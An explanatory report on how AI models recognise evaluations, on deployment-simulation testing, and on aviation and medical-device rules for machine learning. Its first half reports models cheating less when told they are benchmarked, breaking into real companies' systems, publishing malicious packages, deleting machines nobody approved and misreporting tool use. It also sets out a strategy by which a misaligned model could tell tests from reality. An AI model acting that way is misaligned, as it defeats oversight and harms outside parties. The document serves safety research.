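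OpenAI's models show no steady trend in evaluation awareness. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that an early version of GPT-5.5 mentioned being in an alignment test in 43% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16%. GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length. GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of it, according to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These counts also depend on how readable a model's reasoning is. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6 Astra may have recognised more tests than it mentioned.

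Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured this effect by giving models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A developer who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the sentence would have measured about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it. The result is tentative because it covers one sentence and one test environment.

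### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make a test look like real use is to take it from real use. OpenAI introduced this method in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations" and now calls it deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Sample conversations at random from recent use of an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
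2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as a forecast.
5. After release, make the same count on real conversations and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use, before they looked at the real rates.

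When a misbehavior rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests, which used deliberately difficult prompts. The forecast rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Overall, however, they were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, partly because many rates barely changed.

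The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

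They also measured how often GPT-5.2 could tell replayed conversations from real ones. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it came from a test. Other monitors searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how people oversee or grade it. The table gives percentages of conversations. Scheming means secretly pursuing aims the developer did not intend, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

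| | Real use | Replayed | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38 | 5.12 | 99.99 | 100 |
| Reasoning mentions an evaluation | 0.018 | 0.007 | 26.8 | 1.2 |
| Metagaming | 0.12 | 0.076 | 61.87 | 76.03 |

The judging model relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Replay removes those signs, so under the formula above, nearly every replayed conversation counts as evidence.

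The burden falls on the testers, who need computing power and access to users' conversations. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but it is a weaker guide to how models will behave. Using it, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted in 64% of comparisons which of two models would misbehave less.

When an agent's session is replayed, the agent may again make tool calls that are missing from the recording. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the missing answers in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one in only 11.6% of cases. When the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool answers and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would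 give. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes a fault exposed by a replay of internal work. A user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and stopped the programs running on them.

Testing on past conversations is still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Past conversations also include only the kinds of work that people gave to an earlier model.

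### When models took the real internet for a simulation

Developers can also make a test realistic by connecting it to real systems, and in 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had done so by accident. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that, because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the exercises, the machines were in fact online. Anthropic found three incidents in July and a fourth in August:

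- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded data about its users and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, but stopped when it concluded that the system was real.
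- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up. A fault in the test software prevented this, and it went on to break into an outsider's machine.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed the prompt. It revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each step in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was dealing with real systems at only 1% of its steps.

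The researchers then reran the model from a point just before it committed to publishing the package and gave it stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. In 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, it acknowledged that the target might be real, but it still went outside the exercise in roughly 45%, as often as before. It abandoned its planned route only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured finishing the task. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack.

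Evaluation awareness can mislead testers in either direction. Fable 5.2 cheated less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, so its tests could make it look better than it is. Mythos 5 used the supposed simulation as an excuse for harmful actions, so its tests could make it look worse. But the same habit is dangerous whenever the model mistakes real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic suspects that training encourages this mistake because so much of it takes place in simulated environments.

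Anthropic later rebuilt the situation as a true simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the setting was fake, so the company is unsure how far the rates apply to real systems.

A perfect score on a safety test is hard to interpret. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI built a test based on this incident. In the test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra may respect limits better, or it may have recognised the test.

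Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. Clear instructions about which systems were part of the exercise might also have helped. Anthropic now runs monitors that halt a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and it sets security requirements for outside companies. But isolation makes a test less realistic, because a sealed environment lacks most of what a deployed model would find. Giving a model real access is also dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions there.

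### Situations too expensive to stage

Replay and isolation help with situations that testers can copy, but Vojta and Tomáš argue in *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* (2026) that the situations with the highest stakes are too expensive to copy. They consider a hypothetical model that is capable, plans ahead, has aims that conflict with people's, and knows roughly how developers test models. They ask only whether tests before release would expose such a model, and do not claim that one is likely.

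A model that intends to do harm only outside tests can behave well by default and, without needing proof that it is in the real world, estimate how many resources it would take to fake its current situation. If someone asks whether it would like to rule the world, the question could be a test that took a minute to write, so the model gives a harmless answer. If it is helping a leading AI company develop its next model, with years of consistent research data, working computers and colleagues who reply, faking the situation would take more resources than almost any tester would commit. The model can then be confident that an opportunity to do harm is genuine.

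The effort of building a fake grows quickly as details are added, because they must all agree with each other. Ten facts form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 1,000 facts form 499,500. The tester has to keep every pair consistent, because a model can detect the fake from only a few conflicts. Developers will also use a powerful model for important problems, since that is why they built it, and such problems usually involve a great deal of real information. Vojta and Tomáš conclude that, for this kind of model, passing every test before release provides no assurance about later behaviour. They conjecture that more important problems take more effort to fake, but they do not prove it.

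One reader replied that testers could make up the environment as the model explored it, and rewind whenever the model noticed a mistake. Vojta answered that in a complex situation they would have to rewind constantly, and might end up building most of the environment anyway. Another suggestion was that testers in 2032 could convincingly simulate 2026. That would be too late, because a model that acted on a real opportunity in 2026 would already have done the damage.

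The 2026 incidents suggest that current models do not reliably reason this way. Anthropic's internal research model tested whether its internet was real and decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, which no tester could have afforded to build. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its task. But Vojta and Tomáš report that current models can already describe much of the strategy when asked how a misaligned AI would respond to oversight.

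The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described a related problem, which he calls generalization without room for mistakes. Developers can train and test a model only where a mistake is survivable, but they need it to behave well where a single mistake could be irreversible. This is difficult even if the model never tries to recognise a test, because the situations differ in other ways. OpenAI learned that its forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by checking real conversations after release, but developers cannot correct a forecast this way when the first failure could be irreversible.

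### What the remedies cost

Training a model to behave the same in both modes would sacrifice the least capability if it worked, because the finished model could keep all its information and tools. But a developer can misjudge how much such training sacrifices, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. Weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that version. It now calls the decision a mistake and no longer believes that the exercises were a major cause of laziness. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), a version with more such exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

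Developers can also ask the model to cooperate, for example by examining its surroundings no more than the task requires and by reporting when it becomes sure that it is or isn't in a test. Users would lose little useful capability, but this approach depends on the model following instructions throughout a long task. In reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

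Vojta and Tomáš are most hopeful about tests built from an organisation's own work. An AI company can hide a test of sabotage among its real research tasks with far less effort than an outsider would need to invent a realistic company, but the tests take extra compute. If the model cannot tell the tests from the real tasks and misbehaves at random, then with N tests for every real task, its first misbehaviour falls in a test with probability N/(N + 1). One test per real task therefore gives a 50% chance of catching the model before it misbehaves in real work, at twice the compute. Nine tests give 90% at ten times the compute, and 99 give 99% at a hundred times. A company that runs one test for every hundred real tasks has a chance of about 1%. These figures assume that people recognise the misbehaviour when they see it, which may be hard if the model has written a 100-page business plan.

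Monitoring real use takes less work, since nobody has to build a simulated environment, but it can require a lot of computing power. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment whenever outside customers use it with tools, and describes the compute required as significant. Monitors can also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic's filters against hacking would have blocked the three main incidents, but the company leaves them out of cybersecurity tests because they would also block the exercises. Some harms become visible only when it is too late to undo them.

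Giving the model less information reduces its usefulness most directly. Developers have to restrict information in real use as well as in tests, because if they cut off the internet only during tests, a model could treat internet access as evidence that it is probably in use. They could instead lower the quality of real data to what they can fake, for instance by reducing a camera's resolution to that of their artificial video. Or they could give the model only the information each task requires, although Vojta and Tomáš expect staff under time pressure to approve all its requests for more. Vojta and Tomáš reject adding deliberate errors to the data in real use so that errors no longer reveal a test. A model would soon learn that the information essential to its task was always correct, and if developers falsified that too, a self-driving car might crash.

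How much usefulness a model loses this way depends on its job. An agent that compares invoices with orders needs only those two documents, and a tester can easily invent both. A model that helps design its successor needs the company's real research and would be of little use without it.

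## What aviation and medical-device regulators require of machine learning

The maker of an aircraft system or a medical device has to convince a regulator that it has been tested enough before release, whereas the developer of a chatbot can largely decide this alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting rules that in effect make testability a condition of approval. Developers must state the conditions in which a learned system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and prevent the system from learning once it is in service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets device makers update a model after approval, but only within limits the agency has reviewed in advance.

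### Why the old method of certification does not fit

Engineers of conventional aircraft software write down what a system must do, divide these requirements into smaller ones, and trace each piece of source code back to a requirement. An inspector can therefore see why each line of code exists. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that this method fails for learned systems because a training program produces the model's detailed design, and nobody can trace that design directly to what the system is supposed to do.

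EASA's approach to machine learning is learning assurance, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes as the equivalent of development assurance for traditional software. Developers document and check the data, the training process and the resulting model instead of tracing code. EASA set out the objectives in Concept Paper Issue 2 (March 2024), which is not binding but which developers can use to prepare an application until formal rules exist.

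The formal rules began with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published in November 2025 and which contains general requirements for all of aviation. A second notice will fit these requirements into the rules for each area. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from pilot licensing to ground handling. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, reported that EASA planned the second notice for 2026. It had not appeared by 10 September 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Comments on the first notice had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

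The draft industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is meant to give engineers a recognised process for developing aviation systems that use machine learning. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard among almost 150 under development.

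### Declaring where the system will operate

For EASA, evidence that a system is safe always refers to a declared operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system should work. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that the training, validation and test data must accurately represent that domain. Developers must also keep the three datasets independent and be able to trace where the data came from.

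One of the example applications in Issue 2 is a system that guides a landing aircraft by camera. Suppose that its developers describe the domain by six quantities and divide each into ranges: 10 for the distance to the runway, 10 for the horizontal angle, 5 for the vertical angle, 5 for the height of the sun, 4 for visibility and 3 for the runway surface. This gives

10 × 10 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 30,000

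combinations. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 error-free test images for each combination, or 9 million in all. If the developers accept only the best of the four visibility ranges and three of the five sun heights, 4,500 combinations remain, and 1.35 million images are enough. The capability cost is that pilots must land without the system in haze or at dusk.

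A declared domain protects people only if a detector registers when the aircraft leaves it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the main US scientific advisory body, points out that this detector may itself be a learned component that makes mistakes. If fog is outside the domain, 2% of landings take place in fog, and the detector misses 5% of them, the system will operate outside its domain undetected on one landing in 1,000.

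### Comparing the trained model with the installed one

Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small processor in the aircraft. They may round its weights to fewer digits or remove connections that seem unimportant. Issue 2 therefore requires separate verification of the trained model and the installed one. Developers must show that the conversion has not damaged the properties they established after training, and also test the installed model itself. This is reasonable, because rounding alone can change a language model's answer.

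The comparison is one of the easier tests in the framework to run because it needs no labelled data. Engineers run both models on the same inputs and treat the trained model's output as the expected answer, much as they can use the ACAS Xu table to check the networks that imitate it. If the two models agree on all 3,000 representative inputs, the engineers can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one in 1,000, but this doesn't show that either model is right.

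### Limits on autonomy and on critical functions

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels according to their relationship with people:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight |
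| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

Issue 2 gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 3 that also explores Level 3, including operations with no person present, and invited comments until 12 August. The paper for the aviation authorities warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little. The person needs training, a workable way to override the system, and a realistic role in abnormal conditions.

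Aviation standards grade airborne functions by how much harm a failure could do, from A, where it could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 will not apply to any function above level C, which covers failures classed as major, such as one that greatly increases the crew's workload.

This limit makes test results much more useful. Regulators of large aircraft generally accept major failures at rates of up to about one in 100,000 flight hours, compared with one in a billion for catastrophic failures. By the rule of three, testers need 300,000 hours without a failure to show that a system meets the first rate, which a hundred simulators could complete in 125 days. Showing that it meets the second would take 10,000 times as long. Even 300,000 hours without a failure would not be enough for approval on their own, because, strictly speaking,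 the severity grades determine how rigorous the development must be, and engineers do not assign a failure rate to software.

### Which designs the rules favour

| Design | EASA | ARP6983/ED-324, first issue |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning (from labelled examples), frozen before use | Covered | Covered up to level C |
| Unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data) | Covered | Not covered |
| Reinforcement learning | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Planned for the second issue |
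| Learning during service | Not permitted in certified systems | Not covered |
| AI based on written rules and logic | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Outside its subject |

The rules favour a small model with a narrow task, labelled data and fixed weights. The ACAS Xu networks fit this description, although collision avoidance may be too safety-critical for the first issue of the standard to cover. EASA noted in Issue 2 that aviation's high safety standards were already leading some applicants to return to AI based on written knowledge, with rules that people can read.

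The rules also favour systems that advise. FOR-DEC AI, one of the ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September 2026, helps a flight crew organise information and compare options. Ryan reports that its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, wants the crew to be able to trace the software's reasoning and leaves every decision to the pilot.

### What a frozen model gives up

EASA's proposal requires developers to retrain a model offline, test the new version and install it through a documented change process, because a model that kept learning in service would soon differ from the one they had tested. Aircraft of the same type would also end up with different models, depending on where each had flown, and earlier test results would apply less and less to those models. Operators must also monitor the system in service for declining performance.

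A frozen model cannot adjust to a worn sensor, an unfamiliar airport or a new type of drone until the next update. The National Academies argue that this matters a great deal in "open worlds", where a system will meet new things even inside its operating domain. They say the system must detect anything new, and its developers must then collect examples, retrain the model and often change how the system responds. A ban on learning in service is therefore tolerable only if updates arrive quickly enough.

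Suppose that a model makes errors on 1% of its decisions just after training, and that changes in its surroundings raise this steadily to 3% over a year. With yearly updates, the error rate averages 2%. With quarterly updates, it never rises above 1.5% and averages 1.25%. A model that adapted immediately and never learned anything wrong would stay at 1%. Freezing the model between updates therefore adds one error per hundred decisions with yearly updates and a quarter as many with quarterly ones, so many of the extra errors come from slow approval.

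### Medical devices with approved plans for change

The FDA has a way to reduce that delay. Ordinarily, the maker of an approved medical device must submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without applying again. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over such plans in December 2022, and the agency's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

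- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making it, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way users will receive and learn about the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software uses machine learning to show medical staff how to move an ultrasound probe to capture usable images of the heart. Its maker, Caption Health, submitted a plan for later modifications as part of its application.

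Suppose a company wants its ultrasound software to support new probes. The plan might allow the company to retrain the model on images from a new probe and release the update, provided that specialists judge at least 90% of the resulting scans usable and performance on the old probes does not decline. Diagnosing heart disease would be a new use of the software, so the company would have to submit a new application for it.

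The plan makes the tests part of the approval, so their quality matters more than usual. If an inadequate update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 20 such versions on fresh samples, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same test images for many versions is also risky, because the developers may gradually fit the model to them. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts and keeps some test data hidden from the developers.

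The FDA's guidance allows software to install updates automatically, which is closer to learning in service than anything EASA's proposal permits. Under both, however, each new version must pass tests set in advance.

### Average accuracy and safety engineering

The National Academies conclude that current learned components do not meet the standards for safety-critical systems. Machine learning developers usually try to reduce average error over all their data, and training tends to trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Safety engineers have to consider each dangerous situation, however rare.

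Suppose a vision system is right 99.9% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog. If fog makes up 1% of the test data, its overall accuracy is 99.4%, which may look good enough. On a route with fog 10% of the time, its accuracy falls to 94.9%. Medical systems have the same problem. The study describes image-reading software that learns from patients at a university hospital and then makes more errors at hospitals that serve different populations, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

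The study recommends dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm. A separate team should specify and collect the test data, so that the developers' oversights do not carry over into the tests. The testers should also check whether the system relies on irrelevant cues. One system that appeared to distinguish bears from dogs was using snow in the background to identify bears. Changing the background in the test images would reveal this fault.

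Even this approach assumes that the held-back examples engineers use to test a novelty detector resemble the new inputs it will receive after release. Nobody can check that assumption beforehand. The study calls for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with safety engineering.

### Too heavy, too vague or too lenient

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports warnings that complying with EASA's rules may require significant investment, especially from firms with limited resources. EASA's main reply is that the evidence it demands should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. Low-risk applications can therefore proceed with less evidence, but EASA insists that AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation.

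Developers are also unsure what will satisfy the regulator. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. This leaves room for new methods, but a small company may have to invent one and then persuade EASA to accept it. ARP6983/ED-324 should reduce this uncertainty once it is final.

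The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose workings nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical tasks. It warns against rules that might give AI even limited operational authority, as Level 2 appears to do. EASA responds that its framework adds requirements as a system's authority grows, and that operators must understand a system's limits well enough to intervene.

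Large models fit this framework worst, because nobody can easily state the operating domain of a model that accepts any text, or show that its training data represent that domain. Freezing the weights also achieves less, because the model's behaviour still changes with its prompt, tools and any notes it keeps between tasks. Issue 2 left large language models for later guidance. The National Academies state that engineers cannot feasibly scale existing verification methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for such models, and describe verification as orders of magnitude behind current vision models. Verifiers have since solved problems for VGGNet-16, a network their study named as a challenge.

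For now, companies can most easily use a large model where something else checks its output. In flight, run time assurance does the checking. On the ground, EASA's paper for the aviation authorities suggests that a tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. For example, a language model could sort safety reports this way if an analyst checked every result. But if sorting a report takes ten minutes by hand and checking the model's answer takes eight, the model saves only a fifth of the analyst's time.
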